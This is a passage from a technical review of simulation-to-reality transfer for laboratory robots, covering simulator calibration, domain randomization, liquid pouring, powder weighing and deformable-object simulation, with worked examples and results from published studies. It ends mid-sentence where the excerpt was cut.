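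In *Analysis of Randomization Effects on Sim2Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Josifovski, Malmir and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of randomization on a real industrial arm. The arm used two joints to move its tip to a target and hold it there. The score was roughly the negative of the tip's distance from the target, summed over the attempt, so scores closer to zero are better. Randomized training included delays of up to one second, varied joint stiffness and damping, and sensor noise of up to 10%. The best fully randomized policy scored −109 on the real arm, against −143 for the best policy trained without randomization.

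The team then lowered the joint speed during training to match the speed used in the tests and kept the same randomization ranges. The randomized policy scored −197 and the unrandomized one −129. At the lower speed the arm took longer to explore its surroundings, and with so much randomness the policy never learned the task properly, even in simulation. Josifovski and colleagues caution that they have not tested whether these differences are statistically significant. A conventional solver, which calculates the joint movements from the arm's geometry, scored −78 and beat every learned policy. A laboratory therefore has little reason to train a policy for free motion to a known position.

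Domain randomization remains one of the most widely used ways to address the gap between simulation and reality. In 2026 Aljalbout and colleagues credit it with results in dexterous manipulation, four-legged walking and championship-level drone racing. They advise engineers to reduce the gap as far as they can before training and to use methods such as randomization for what remains. They also recommend testing on the real robot afterward, adjusting the simulator to the results and training again. Some newer methods set the randomization ranges from real recordings instead of an engineer's guess. Robots trained in simulation can now do some assembly and tabletop rearrangement, but contact, deformation and variation between materials are still open problems.

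### Policies that adapt as they go

A policy with memory can infer the physical conditions it is operating in and adapt to them, instead of using one cautious behaviour for all conditions. For example, it can grip lightly, detect a slip and tighten. In the block experiments, a policy with memory reached a median of 13 turns on the real hand, compared with 3.5 for a policy without memory.

Akkaya and colleagues looked for signs of this kind of adaptation in their Rubik's cube policy. In simulation, the policy's first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later flips took about 4. A separate network, given the policy's internal memory, correctly predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time, even though the policy had not been trained to store that information. Its predictions about the cube's mass were little better than chance.

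Adaptation takes some experience, and the hand was more likely to drop the cube early in an attempt. This is a drawback in a laboratory, where the first mistake may break a vial.

Training can also use privileged information, meaning facts that a simulator can supply but a real robot can't measure, such as the exact friction coefficient. Peng and colleagues gave the true parameters to the network that evaluated the policy's actions during training, but not to the policy. Another approach trains a teacher policy with access to all the information, then trains a student to copy the teacher using only realistic sensor readings. Rapid motor adaptation, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe, uses privileged information to train an encoder, a network that summarizes how the current environment behaves. The policy adjusts its actions based on that summary.

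### Calibrating the simulator step by step

System identification starts with what engineers call an exciting trajectory, a motion in which every parameter they want to estimate clearly affects the measurements. When a joint turns at constant speed, for example, its friction affects the measurements but its inertia doesn't, so the trajectory needs to include changes of speed and direction.

The next step is to fit the masses and friction. For an arm with rigid links, the joint torques depend linearly on a suitable set of unknowns, such as masses, masses multiplied by distances, and friction coefficients. If $\beta$ lists the unknowns and $\tau$ the measured torques, then

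$$\tau = Y(q, \dot q, \ddot q)\,\beta, \qquad \hat\beta = (Y^\top Y)^{-1} Y^\top \tau$$

The matrix $Y$ is computed from the recorded joint positions, speeds and accelerations. The second formula is ordinary least squares, which gives the $\beta$ with the smallest total squared error. It works only if the robot's motion was varied enough for the inverse to exist.

A carriage that slides along a rail makes a small example. The motor has to supply a force $F = ma + f$, where $m$ is the moving mass, $a$ the acceleration and $f$ a constant friction force. Suppose the engineer measures 3.1, 4.9, 7.2 and 8.8 newtons at accelerations of 0, 1, 2 and 3 m/s². The average acceleration is 1.5 and the average force is 6.0, so least squares gives

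$$\hat m = \frac{(-1.5)(-2.9) + (-0.5)(-1.1) + (0.5)(1.2) + (1.5)(2.8)}{1.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 1.5^2} = \frac{9.7}{5} = 1.94 \text{ kg}$$

and $\hat f = 6.0 - 1.94 \times 1.5 = 3.09$ newtons. The fitted line misses the measurements by at most 0.23 newtons.

If the engineer had recorded only the run at 1 m/s², the data would show just that $m + f = 4.9$. A mass of 1 kg with 3.9 newtons of friction would fit as well as 2 kg with 2.9 newtons. Different parameters can produce the same data, which is called the identifiability problem. Better trajectories solve it in this case, but not always. If the carriage holds a gripper, no motion along the rail can distinguish the gripper's mass from the carriage's. This doesn't matter if the simulated robot only slides along the rail, but it causes errors if the gripper also has to swing.

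To estimate the delay, the engineer commands the arm to move back and forth and finds the time shift that best aligns the command with the measured motion. Camera calibration usually starts with photographs of a printed pattern of known size, which are used to calculate the lens's focal length and distortion. The arm then carries the pattern through several known positions, and a solver computes the camera's position and angle relative to the arm. An error of one degree in the camera's angle misplaces objects 70 cm away by about 1.2 cm.

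A delay can also be confused with an error in camera position. If an arm always moves to the right at 20 cm per second, a delay of 50 milliseconds produces the same error as a camera that is 1 cm out of place. When the arm reverses direction, the error from the delay reverses but the camera error does not, so recording motion in both directions separates them.

Objects raise the same problem as robots. An engineer might slowly loosen a gripper and note the force at which a vial starts to slip. That force gives the ratio of the friction coefficient to the mass, but neither value alone. A 30 g vial with $\mu = 0.30$ and a 20 g vial with $\mu = 0.20$ both slip when each finger presses with 0.49 newtons. Weighing the vial gives the mass, from which the engineer can calculate the friction coefficient.

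When a simulator is too complicated to fit with a linear formula, engineers can fit it by trial and error. Andrychowicz and colleagues moved each finger of the real hand to its limits and then back and forth, and recorded a few minutes of motion. They replayed the same commands in the simulator and adjusted one parameter at a time to reduce the difference between simulated and real joint angles after one second. They fitted 264 values, including each joint's damping and stiffness and the slack in its drive, and used them as the centres of the randomization ranges. They found it important for the centres to be physically reasonable even though the ranges were wide.

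### Fitting the distribution instead of a single value

Calibration needs recordings from the real robot, and engineers have to repeat it when parts wear or someone changes the gripper. Randomization can be done without recordings, but it takes a lot of computing and a good guess at the ranges of the simulator's parameters. Hybrid methods use a small amount of real data to choose the parameter distribution $p(\xi)$.

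SimOpt, a method by Chebotar and colleagues, alternates between training and fitting. It starts with a guess at the distribution, usually a normal distribution with mean and spread $\phi$, and trains a policy on worlds drawn from it. The robot runs this policy a few times. The method then changes $\phi$ so that the same policy produces more similar motions in simulation:

$$\min_{\phi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_{\phi'}}\left[D(\tau_\xi, \tau_{\text{real}})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p_{\phi'} \,\|\, p_\phi) \le \varepsilon$$

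Here $\tau_\xi$ and $\tau_{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real motions, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The constraint keeps the new distribution close to the old one, because a few real runs are weak evidence and the policy has not practiced in very different simulated conditions. Training then resumes with the new distribution. Early demonstrations included opening a drawer and swinging a peg into a hole. The recordings come from the policy's own attempts, so the fit concentrates on the motions the task involves. But collecting them requires running a half-trained policy on the real robot, which is risky near glassware.

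BayesSim, by Ramos, Possas and Fox, estimates which values of $\xi$ could have produced a given recording. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\xi \mid x_{\text{real}}) \propto p(x_{\text{real}} \mid \xi)\, p(\xi)$$

where $x_{\text{real}}$ summarizes the recording. A simulator can generate motions for any $\xi$ but usually can't calculate the probability $p(x_{\text{real}} \mid \xi)$. BayesSim therefore runs the simulator many times with different parameters and trains a neural network on the results, so that the network takes a motion and returns a probability distribution over $\xi$. The engineer then gives it the real recording.

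The resulting distribution can have several peaks or a long ridge, which makes it useful when parameters are hard to identify. For the slipping vial, it would stretch along the line where friction and mass keep the same ratio. A policy trained over that distribution would be exposed to light, slippery vials and heavy, rough ones, but not to combinations inconsistent with the recording. A single least-squares estimate would have given only one point on the line, without showing the uncertainty.

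### Building simulated scenes from images

Someone also has to build the simulated bench, with every rack and instrument in its place. Real-to-sim methods automate part of this work. Aljalbout and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct object shapes from photographs taken at several angles, and newer ones that produce a complete 3D model from a single image. Other methods learn from real photographs how to render the scene from new viewpoints, which makes the simulated camera images more realistic.

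Recovering how things move is harder. A photograph of a closed drawer doesn't show how far it opens or whether it sticks. Recent methods infer hinges and slides from video, but Aljalbout and colleagues report that a considerable gap with reality remains. Mass and friction are also hard to estimate from images. An opaque bottle may look the same full or empty, and a simulator that has the wrong weight for it will produce a bad grasp even if the shape is right. A scene built from images therefore still needs the calibration or randomization described above.

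### Wrong parameters and wrong equations

The examples so far assume that some value of $\xi$ would make the simulator match reality, so better data can correct any wrong parameters. If the simulator's equations are wrong, no value of $\xi$ gives a match, however much data is collected.

Suppose the friction on the carriage's rail rises with speed, from 3 newtons at 0.1 metres per second to 6 newtons at 0.4. The simulator's equation has only a constant $f$. An engineer who calibrates it at the lower speed gets 3 newtons, which is half the true value at the higher speed. Fitting both speeds together gives 4.5 newtons, which is too high at the lower speed and too low at the higher one. The fitted value is a compromise that depends on which motions the engineer recorded, rather than a property of the rail. The mismatched friction coefficients that Acosta and colleagues fitted to cube tosses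 were compromises of this kind.

Domain randomization works somewhat better here. If training varies $f$ between 2 and 7 newtons, the range includes the values at both speeds, and a policy that keeps correcting its position may do well at either. But because $f$ stays constant within each simulated attempt, a policy with memory may estimate it at 3 newtons during a slow approach, keep that estimate, and push too weakly when it speeds up.

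In the robot-hand experiments, the 2018 simulator used the wrong equations for the finger joints. It moved the two outer joints of each finger by about the same amount for each command, but in the real hand, as in a human one, the joint nearer the palm bends before the one at the tip. Changing the damping or stiffness could not reproduce this order, so Akkaya and colleagues added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger, then calibrated the new model's parameters. They report that the two changes together improved performance significantly.

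Even crude substitutes for missing physics can help. Andrychowicz and colleagues added random pushes, delays and slack as rough approximations, and without them the median fell from 13 turns to 2. Random pushes can stand in for many small effects that vary from moment to moment, but not for effects that change the task itself. For example, a robot can't learn that real bags fold by training on a rigid simulated bag, even if the simulator pushes the bag at random.

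Another option is to learn the simulator's errors from data. A residual model is a network that predicts the difference between the simulator's next state and the real one, and adds it to the simulator's output. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend this approach when the physics model rests on badly wrong assumptions, such as treating a flexible body as rigid. Researchers have used residual models for unmodelled friction and flexibility, and for a soft arm driven by air pressure. The quality of the correction depends on the recordings used for training, so a network trained on slow motions has little basis for correcting fast ones.

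Engineers can usually tell whether the parameters or the equations were wrong by testing the calibrated simulator on a motion they did not use for the fit, preferably a faster one or one with a heavier load. If only the parameters were wrong, the remaining errors should look like sensor noise. If the equations are wrong, the errors follow a pattern, such as consistently too little friction at high speeds, and the best-fitting parameters change from one recording to the next.

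Another option may be to avoid the conditions in which the equations fail. Aljalbout and colleagues point to manipulation experiments in which slow, steady motion made transfer more reliable. Laboratory work often allows a robot to move this way. Moving at a quarter of the speed also reduces the position error from a delayed command to a quarter.

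## Pouring liquids and weighing powders

Slow, steady motion makes a rigid vial easier to simulate, but it can make a liquid harder to simulate. Water poured quickly from a beaker falls in a clean arc that depends mostly on gravity, while a slow trickle clings to the lip and runs down the outside of the glass. The trickle depends on surface tension and on how readily water wets glass, and fast simulators leave out or approximate both. Powders are also hard to simulate, because some run off a spatula like dry sand and others stick to it and then drop in a lump.

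### How simulators represent a liquid

Robot simulators usually divide a liquid into thousands of particles, each representing a small volume. A single position and orientation is enough to describe a vial, but not a liquid, which can take any shape.

Smoothed-particle hydrodynamics computes the forces between these particles. In the version that Schenck and Fox (2017), in *Reasoning About Liquids via Closed-Loop Simulation*, describe, the program first estimates the density at a point $r$ from the particles nearby:

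$$\rho(r) = \sum_j m_j\, W(|r - r_j|, h)$$

Here $m_j$ and $r_j$ are the mass and position of particle $j$, and $W$ is a weight that shrinks with distance and is zero beyond $h$. Where particles crowd together, the density exceeds the liquid's normal density $\rho_0$, and the pressure $p = c^2(\rho - \rho_0)$, where $c$ is the speed of sound, pushes them apart. The program adds gravity, viscosity (a drag between neighbours that move at different speeds) and surface tension, which pulls particles at the surface inward. Then it moves every particle a small step and repeats the calculation.

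Position-based dynamics skips most of the force calculations. It moves each particle to where its current velocity would carry it, shifts the particles until they no longer overlap, and calculates new velocities from the shifts. This is fast and stable but less accurate. *FluidLab* (Xian, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers doubt its accuracy where liquids meet solids.

Xian and colleagues used the material point method, which combines particles with a fixed grid. At each step, the simulator transfers the particles' mass and momentum to the surrounding grid cells. It then updates the velocities and handles contact with solid objects on the grid, before transferring the new velocities back to the particles. The method can also simulate materials such as ice cream, whose viscosity falls as stress rises.

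With all of these methods, finer detail takes more computing time. A particle with a radius of 1 mm holds about 4.2 microlitres. Resolving 50 mL of water to 1 microlitre takes about 50,000 particles, and halving the particle radius multiplies their number by eight. Schenck and Fox used between 2,000 and 8,000 particles. Xian and colleagues used about 100,000 and computed 60 steps a second on a desktop graphics card. Each step covered 2 milliseconds, so a ten-second pour would take about 83 seconds to compute, and 10,000 practice pours run one after another would take almost ten days. In *Fetch My Beer* (September 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues still described fluid simulation as too computationally demanding for online reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error while the simulator runs.

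### What the fast versions leave out

More particles don't help with physics that the simulator omits. Surface tension is the most important case for small volumes. In a body of water of size $L$, gravity produces pressure differences of about $\rho g L$, and surface tension produces differences of about $\sigma / L$, where $\sigma$ is 0.072 newtons per metre. The two are equal at

$$L = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{\rho g}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.072}{1000 \times 9.81}} \approx 2.7 \text{ mm}$$

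Below this size, surface tension dominates. A thick stream from a wide beaker is mostly larger than this, while a hanging drop, the trickle under a lip and the liquid in a narrow pipette tip are this size or smaller. A simulator without surface tension may therefore predict most of a large pour correctly but get the dripping at the end wrong.

Some liquid stays behind as a film on the glass after a pour. A film 0.05 mm thick over 100 cm² holds 0.5 mL, but it is too thin to represent with simulated particles 2 mm across, so the simulated beaker empties more completely than the real one. In narrow-necked bottles, air has to enter before liquid can leave, so the flow comes in gulps. A simulation that contains only liquid particles has no air to cause this. Many polymer solutions also become less viscous as they flow faster, so a single viscosity fitted to a slow pour will be wrong for a fast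 one. Xian and colleagues list identical settings for water, milk and coffee, so all three behave as the same liquid in their simulation.

Modeling viscosity and surface tension is not always enough to make a simulated liquid match a real one. Schenck and Fox used a simulator that included both and searched for the parameter values that best matched real recordings, but the simulated liquid still drifted visibly from the real one. They reduced the drift by repeatedly pulling the simulated particles toward the places where a camera detected liquid. They also point out that even a nearly perfect simulator would produce errors without the starting amount of liquid in the cup as an input.

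### Pours planned in simulation

Schober, Güldenring and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-based robot manipulation of transparent liquid containers in a laboratory setting*, tested how well a robot can pour when its pouring motions come only from simulation. They automated cell culture with a single robot arm and ordinary laboratory containers. The arm turned each container around the point where liquid leaves it, as a person does, so that the stream stayed over the narrow neck of a flask. Using position-based particles, the team simulated 6,805 pours that differed in container, starting volume, final tilt and how long the container was held at that tilt. For each real pour, software picked the simulated one that best matched the starting volume and the target, and the arm replayed it open-loop.

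In 50 real pours from a cell culture flask, the root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily than a plain average does, was 10.8 mL. The worst pour missed by 49.3 mL. With a media bottle, the root-mean-square error was 29.2 mL. For the flask, most of the error must have come from differences between the simulated pour and the real one, because the best match in the library of simulated pours differed from the request by only 2.3 mL on average, counting errors in starting volume, delivered volume and spillage together.

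The complete system also had to estimate the starting volume from a photograph, which added another error. Over 20 attempts at each target, the root-mean-square error was 21.4 mL for a 30 mL pour and 26.2 mL for a 50 mL pour. Schober and colleagues conclude that the setup is not suitable for precise experiments.

The same robot completed all ten attempts to change the culture medium, so completing a pour is weak evidence of how much was poured. Success rates for pouring often don't account for the amount. In *PourIt!* (2023), a camera-guided robot succeeded in 93.3% of pours into a cup standing on a table and in 60% to 73% of pours into a cup that a person was moving. The pouring task in *LabUtopia* (2025), one of the simulated laboratories mentioned earlier, requires the robot to lift a beaker more than 20 cm, tilt it at the right place, and set it upright again without dropping it, but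 does not specify a volume to pour.

Xian and colleagues ran four of their simulated tasks on a real arm, also by replaying motions worked out in simulation. The arm stirred patterns into frothed milk, caught ice cream in a cone, mixed sugar into coffee and paddled water to gather floating objects. The four tasks did not include pouring. The team judged by eye that the results were reasonable, though visibly different from the simulation. The real froth was stickier and tended to close up behind the stirrer, and the real ice cream did not come out at a steady rate. Trials like these show that a simulated motion can roughly work on a real arm, but they don't provide an error measurement that a chemist could use.

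A simulator can also train a policy that reacts to what it senses. *The Sound of Simulation* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does this with sound. The pitch of a pour changes as the container fills, so sound can indicate the level even when an opaque cup hides the liquid. Physics engines can't easily compute that sound, so the team took a neural network that generates soundtracks for silent videos, trained it further on 1,031 clips of real pouring, and used it to add sound to simulated pours.

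The policy was then run on a real robot with no training on real robot data, which is called zero-shot transfer. The robot had to pour a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of a container's contents. Over eight combinations of liquid and containers, with 12 pours each, the average error was 33% to 44% of the requested amount, compared with 43% to 68% for a policy trained without sound. Sound improved accuracy, but neither policy was accurate enough to prepare a solution.

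### Measuring how much has left the container

The more accurate systems measure the amount poured during the pour. An early example, *Visual Closed-Loop Control for Pouring Liquids* (2016), also by Schenck and Fox, used camera images to identify the pixels that showed liquid, estimate the volume in the receiving container, and adjust the tilt. *Robot Gaining Accurate Pouring Skills through Self-Supervised Learning and Generalization* (Huang, Wilches and Sun, 2020) reports that this system's average error was 38 mL over 30 pours, and that each pour took about 25 seconds. It also cites a policy trained in simulation that used a camera to read the liquid's height and had an average error of 20 mL over 40 real pours. A system that combined a camera with a weight reading had an error below 5 mL but took 20 to 45 seconds per pour.

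Huang and colleagues trained a robot to pour using weight measurements and human examples, without simulating the fluid. They recorded 284 pours by people, using a motion tracker and a force sensor that measured the amount poured. A network learned to choose the tilting speed from the current angle, the amount poured so far and the target. If someone aimed for 150 mL and poured 165 mL, the training data gave 165 mL as the target, so the inaccurate pour became a correct example of pouring 165 mL. On the robot, the mean error for five similar containers ranged from 4.1 to 12.4 mL, and pours took 2.8 to 7.6 seconds, about as long as a person needs. With very different containers, the mean error could exceed 50 mL until the robot had practised with them.

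A robot can also weigh the container it is holding. In *Pouring by Feel*, Piacenza, Lee and Isler (2022) used the torque sensors in an arm's joints to estimate how much weight the container had lost. They trained the system on 250 pours with a force sensor under the receiving container. In 12 test pours of 120 to 260 mL without that force sensor, the robot poured 12.2 mL too little on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 mL. Because the shortfall was nearly constant, adding 12 mL to each target could correct most of it, but the spread grew to 7 mL when the robot poured at new positions.

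Fingertip touch sensors failed at the same task. Using them without the torque readings, the robot overshot by 59 mL on average and emptied the container in six of the 12 pours. Shifting the grip by 1 to 2 mm changed the touch signals too much for the network to estimate the weight. Sensor feedback helps only if the reading depends mainly on the amount of liquid.

Recent robot policies have the same need. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. In *FlowVLA*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 758 demonstrations of pouring water from a coffee pot, which people recorded by driving the robot remotely (teleoperation). The robot had to grasp the pot, pour 100, 200 or 300 g without a scale to guide it, and put the pot back. A standard model missed the target by 67 g on average. Nearly doubling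 the number of demonstrations improved its grasping but didn't reduce the pouring error, which averaged 73 g. Partway through a steady pour, the camera image looks much the same after 100 g as after 200 g, so more images of pouring don't help the model learn when to stop.

Yang and colleagues added a separate network that estimates the mass poured so far, $\hat M$, mainly from a force sensor at the wrist combined with images and joint positions. Another network predicts $\hat T$, the mass that will still run out while the pot turns upright. The robot starts to return the pot when

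$$\hat M + \hat T \ge g$$

where $g$ is the requested mass. This cut the average error to 13.1 g, or about 13 mL. Without the predicted $\hat T$ it was 19.1 g.

In 66 of 123 attempts (53.7%), the robot finished the whole task and poured within 10% of the requested mass of water. Most failures (39) occurred when the robot tried to grasp the coffee pot. It failed after the grasp in another five attempts, and in 13 it completed the task but poured the wrong amount.

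The experiments used different containers, amounts and speeds, so they don't give a strict ranking. Still, a good measurement is probably worth more than a better fluid model. Suppose the liquid flows 20% faster than in the simulator. A robot that tilts for the time the simulator predicts for 100 mL will pour 120 mL. A robot with a scale stops when the scale reading plus the liquid it expects to flow out after stopping reaches 100 mL. If it expects 5 mL more and gets 6 mL, it pours 101 mL. The scale measures the combined effect of viscosity, lip shape and starting volume, so the robot doesn't need to know each one. It only needs to predict the flow in the last fraction of a second, and that prediction matters because the robot can't take back what it has poured.

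### Metering instead of pouring

Pipetting machines avoid most of this problem. A piston with a cross-section of 10 mm² that moves 5 mm displaces 50 microlitres, regardless of how full the source container is or how its lip is shaped. The machine's deck fixes where the tip goes, so the geometry is also the same each time. Surface tension even helps, by keeping the liquid from running out of a narrow tip. Bubbles and thick liquids can still cause errors, but an engineer can calibrate for a particular liquid without simulating how it flows.

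In their cell culture work, Schober and colleagues poured media and washing solution because pouring uses less disposable plastic than pipetting and avoids adapting pipettes designed for human hands. They judged pouring unsuitable for the enzyme that loosens cells from the flask, of which only about 0.5 mL is needed per 10 cm² of growing surface. For this they attached a bottle dispenser that delivers set volumes of 1 to 10 mL, so the arm only had to position the flask at the dispenser. Where a laboratory can arrange the work this way, the accuracy of small volumes depends on the dispenser and hardly at all on the robot's skill.

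### Powders that flow and powders that stick

No equally general device exists for powders. Commercial dosing machines work well for particular materials, but Radulov, Wright and colleagues (2025) note in *FLIP* that existing systems often perform poorly when the powders vary. Dry, free-flowing grains fall from a spatula a few at a time, while cohesive powders clump, stick to the tool and then fall unpredictably. Many powders also absorb moisture, so the same powder can behave differently on a humid day.

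A standard measure of how well a powder flows is the angle of repose, the slope of the pile it forms when it runs out of a funnel. If the pile has height $h$ and base diameter $d$, then $\tan\theta = 2h/d$. On a base 100 mm wide, a free-flowing powder with an angle of 28° forms a pile about 27 mm high, while flour, at 51°, forms one about 62 mm high.

Radulov and colleagues used this measurement to calibrate a position-based simulation. They treated the grains as spheres, all the same size and mass within each simulation, and adjusted friction, cohesion, adhesion and other values until the simulated pile had the right slope. These values included the strength of gravity, which could range from 0.3 to 1.1 times a standard setting. As with the friction coefficients fitted to cube tosses, the fitted values may not match the real properties of the grains. Several different combinations can produce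 the same slope. The team trained on such combinations for a range of slopes, starting with the powders that flow best.

The robot weighed powder by tilting and shaking a spatula over a container on a laboratory balance. At each step, the policy received the weight dispensed so far, the target weight and the angle of the spatula. Its average error on real powders was 2.12 mg, compared with 6.11 mg for a policy trained with ordinary domain randomization, which varied the grain properties without reference to measured slopes. Randomization can work well on suitable powders. Radulov and colleagues cite an earlier system, by Kadokawa and colleagues, that used it to reach errors below 1 mg.

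A follow-up, *Tool-Policy Co-Design for Powder Weighing in Laboratory Automation* (Radulov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also used a computer search to redesign the spoon. The search varied the spoon's width and depth and the heights of 14 small spikes around its rim, which restrict how powder leaves it. It trained a policy for each design. One search took 200,000 simulated attempts and almost eight days on four workstations. The team 3D-printed the best designs and tested them with no further training. The table gives the average error in milligrams for a target of 15 mg, over ten runs per powder. "Free-flowing" covers sand, sugar, salt and semolina.

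| Spoon | Free-flowing | Sodium bicarbonate (43°) | Pectin (46°) | Flour (51°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.93 | 4.45 | 3.58 | 12.91 |
| Best from a coarse first search | 1.17 | 3.62 | 8.21 | 11.41 |
| Best from the full search | 0.81 | 1.98 | 2.71 | 7.69 |

Simulation worked well for free-flowing powders. The best spoon had an error of 0.92 mg in simulation and 0.81 mg on the robot. Simulated scores could separate good spoons from bad ones but could not rank the good ones. In the search that produced this spoon, the three finalists had simulated errors of 0.86, 0.92 and 0.95 mg and real errors of 1.05, 0.81 and 0.91 mg, respectively, so the one with the best simulated score did worst on the robot.

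The simulated powders had angles between 28° and 41°, and the results became unreliable outside that range. The team left out highly cohesive powders because simulating clumps would have taken too much computing. The spoon from the first search improved on the standard one for free-flowing powders but more than doubled the error for pectin. With flour, even the best spoon was off by about half the target amount.

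The policy received the weight from the balance at every step but could not correct these runs. If a spoon has delivered 10 mg of flour and an 8 mg clump then falls, the total jumps to 18 mg before the policy can respond, and the robot has no way to remove the excess. With some of the poorer spoons, no powder came out. The figures also don't cover scooping, because the researchers tuned that motion by hand so that each spoon started with a suitable amount of powder.

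Other powder tasks have had less attention. *Differentiable Skill Optimisation for Powder Manipulation in Laboratory Automation* (2025) reviews earlier work on grinding, weighing, scooping, scraping and dispensing, but reports no systematic work on planning how a robot should carry powder from place to place. In *Compact Task-Aligned Imitation Learning for Laboratory Automation* (2026), Suzuki, Nakamura and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to scoop powder and tip it into a test tube, using 400 human demonstrations and no simulation. The robot succeeded in nine of ten trials, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 60% to 98%. Replaying a recorded motion failed every time. The task had no target weight, so it tested the handling of the spoon and tube rather than dosing.

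Some material sticks to a vial instead of flowing out, so chemists scrape the inside to recover as much of a costly sample as possible. *Accelerating Laboratory Automation Through Robot Skill Learning For Sample Scraping* (2022) describes a policy that learned the motion in a simulation of a robot arm, a scraper and a vial, as a first step toward automating the preparation of crystals. A scraper that presses too lightly leaves the sample behind, while one that presses too hard may jam or break the glass. The right force depends on the material, so the system in *Learning Adaptive Force Control for Contact-Rich Sample Scraping with Heterogeneous Materials* (2026) uses a policy that adjusts the force as it works, and sensors that locate the material stuck to the wall.

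## Tubing, films, bags and gloves

Roboticists call tubing, films, bags and gloves deformable objects because their shapes change when a robot handles them. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid vial, but a simulator usually stores a sheet of film as a mesh of points with three coordinates each, so a mesh of 5,000 points takes 15,000 numbers. A gripper holds the film at one or two places and can move the rest only by pulling on it.

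Soft objects also cover parts of themselves. The upper layer of a crumpled bag hides the lower one, and a camera may not show where the opening is. The layers touch in many places, and the physics engine has to find all these contacts and keep the layers from passing through one another.

### How simulators represent soft objects

A mass-spring model represents the object as small masses joined by springs. Its parameters are the masses and the stiffness and damping of each spring, which depend on the mesh as well as the material. For example, a soft tube might be 100 mm long, with an outer diameter of 8 mm, an inner diameter of 5 mm and a Young's modulus (resistance to stretching) of 3 megapascals. Stretching it by 1 mm takes about 0.92 newtons. In a model with ten springs in a row, each spring needs a stiffness of 9.2 newtons per mm, but with twenty each needs 18.4, so values fitted on one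 mesh are wrong for a finer one.

Finite-element models divide the object into small triangles or blocks and calculate the forces in each from the properties of the material. They need its density, thickness, Young's modulus $E$ and Poisson's ratio $\nu$, which describes how much it narrows when stretched. An engineer can measure these on a sample and use them with any reasonably fine mesh. Woven fabric needs separate values along and across the weave. For a film of thickness $t$, the resistance to bending is

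$$D = \frac{E t^3}{12(1 - \nu^2)}$$

so overestimating the thickness by 10% makes the simulated film 33% too stiff in bending.

Position-based models, which are also used for liquids, move the points directly to bring neighbours to the right distance apart. Each pass corrects a fraction $s$ of the error, between 0 and 1, so for a single stretched link $(1-s)^n$ of the error remains after $n$ passes. With $s = 0.1$, 35% of the excess stretch remains after 10 passes and 12% after 20. The simulated film therefore becomes stiffer as the number of passes increases, and $s$ cannot be looked up in a table of material properties.

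A chain of rigid links with springs at the joints can approximate a cable or tube with less computation. Each joint needs a stiffness and a damping value. If the cable keeps a bend after handling, the model also needs a rate at which each joint's resting angle drifts toward its current angle.

All of these models also need friction values, which are hard to measure for soft materials. In *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the stretching and bending stiffness of fabrics with laboratory instruments, but they tuned friction and damping on one garment and used the same values for all the others.

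### Simulated cloth compared with real cloth

In *Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation*, Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues (2023) had two robot arms hold a 50 by 70 cm cloth by its corners and either swing it quickly through the air or lower it slowly and drag it across a table. The team fitted each simulator's parameters to each of three cloths and each motion, then measured the average distance from points on the simulated cloth to the nearest point on the real one. Lower scores are better, and the ranges cover the three cloths.

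| Simulator | Cloth model | Fast swing | Slow drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | Mass-spring | 0.067–0.079 | 0.076–0.083 |
| SOFA | Mass-spring or finite-element | 0.061–0.078 | 0.073–0.102 |
| Bullet | Finite-element | 0.116–0.155 | 0.078–0.097 |
| Flex | Position-based | 0.160–0.168 | 0.072–0.080 |
| Two real cloths compared with each other | None | 0.036–0.054 | 0.022–0.023 |

Even after fitting, every simulated cloth differed more from its real counterpart than the real chequered and linen cloths differed from each other. Bullet's finite-element cloth, though the more physical model, did worse in the fast swing than MuJoCo's springs. The score is also lenient because it compares each simulated point with the nearest real point, which may belong to a different part of the cloth. A cloth lying upside down in the right outline would therefore score well.

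Better models and measured properties help mainly with slow motion. Hu and colleagues built a finite-element simulator and tested it on the same chequered cloth. In the slow drag, its error was 0.039, compared with 0.072 for Flex. In the fast swing, the gap was much smaller, at 0.062 compared with 0.067 for MuJoCo. In their comparison of simulators on real garments, some of the worst faults appeared when a simulated gripper had to hold the fabric. PyBullet's gripper failed to grasp it or passed through it, and Isaac Sim's fabric often twisted or inflated on contact. The finite-element simulator does not yet cover wet fabric, though wet film and gloves are common in a laboratory.

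### Cables, ropes and tubing

A crude model can still be good enough for training. In *SILO*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to route a rope through U-shaped clips. They modeled the rope as a chain of rigid links whose settings do not correspond to ordinary material properties. The robot used standard motion planning to grasp the rope and carry it to each clip, then used the learned policy to thread it. The policy received the estimated positions of four points on the rope instead of camera images.

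With no training on the real robot, the system succeeded in 24 of 24 attempts with one clip, 22 of 24 with two and 18 of 24 with three. An earlier system that learned from thousands of human demonstrations succeeded in 19, 14 and 12. The policy also routed an Ethernet cable and a charger cable through three clips in 18 of 24 attempts each, and a thicker HDMI cable in 14.

Two choices greatly affected the results of a harder test with one clip and 20 fixed starting positions. The first was to vary the simulated rope's starting position by up to 40 cm, which raised the number of successes on the real robot from 5 to 15. The second was to keep the simulator running during the real attempt. At each step, the simulator carried out the policy's action and the real arm moved to the resulting joint angles. When the team instead tuned the simulated controller to match the real one and sent the policy's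 actions straight to the arm, the policy never succeeded without a collision penalty in training and succeeded 10 times with one. The tuned controller was still off by an average of 0.5 degrees per joint, which moves the gripper by 6 mm if the joint is 70 cm away.

The corresponding lab task is pushing tubing onto a fitting. No published study appears to show a laboratory robot doing this, so any estimate has to rely on results for cables and ropes. Those results are a fair guide to bringing the end of a tube to the fitting, but not to pushing it on. A barbed fitting is wider than the tube's bore, so the tube wall has to stretch, which a model built as a chain of rigid links can't represent.

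The tube may also buckle. If a gripper holds it a distance $L$ from its free end, it buckles at a force of roughly

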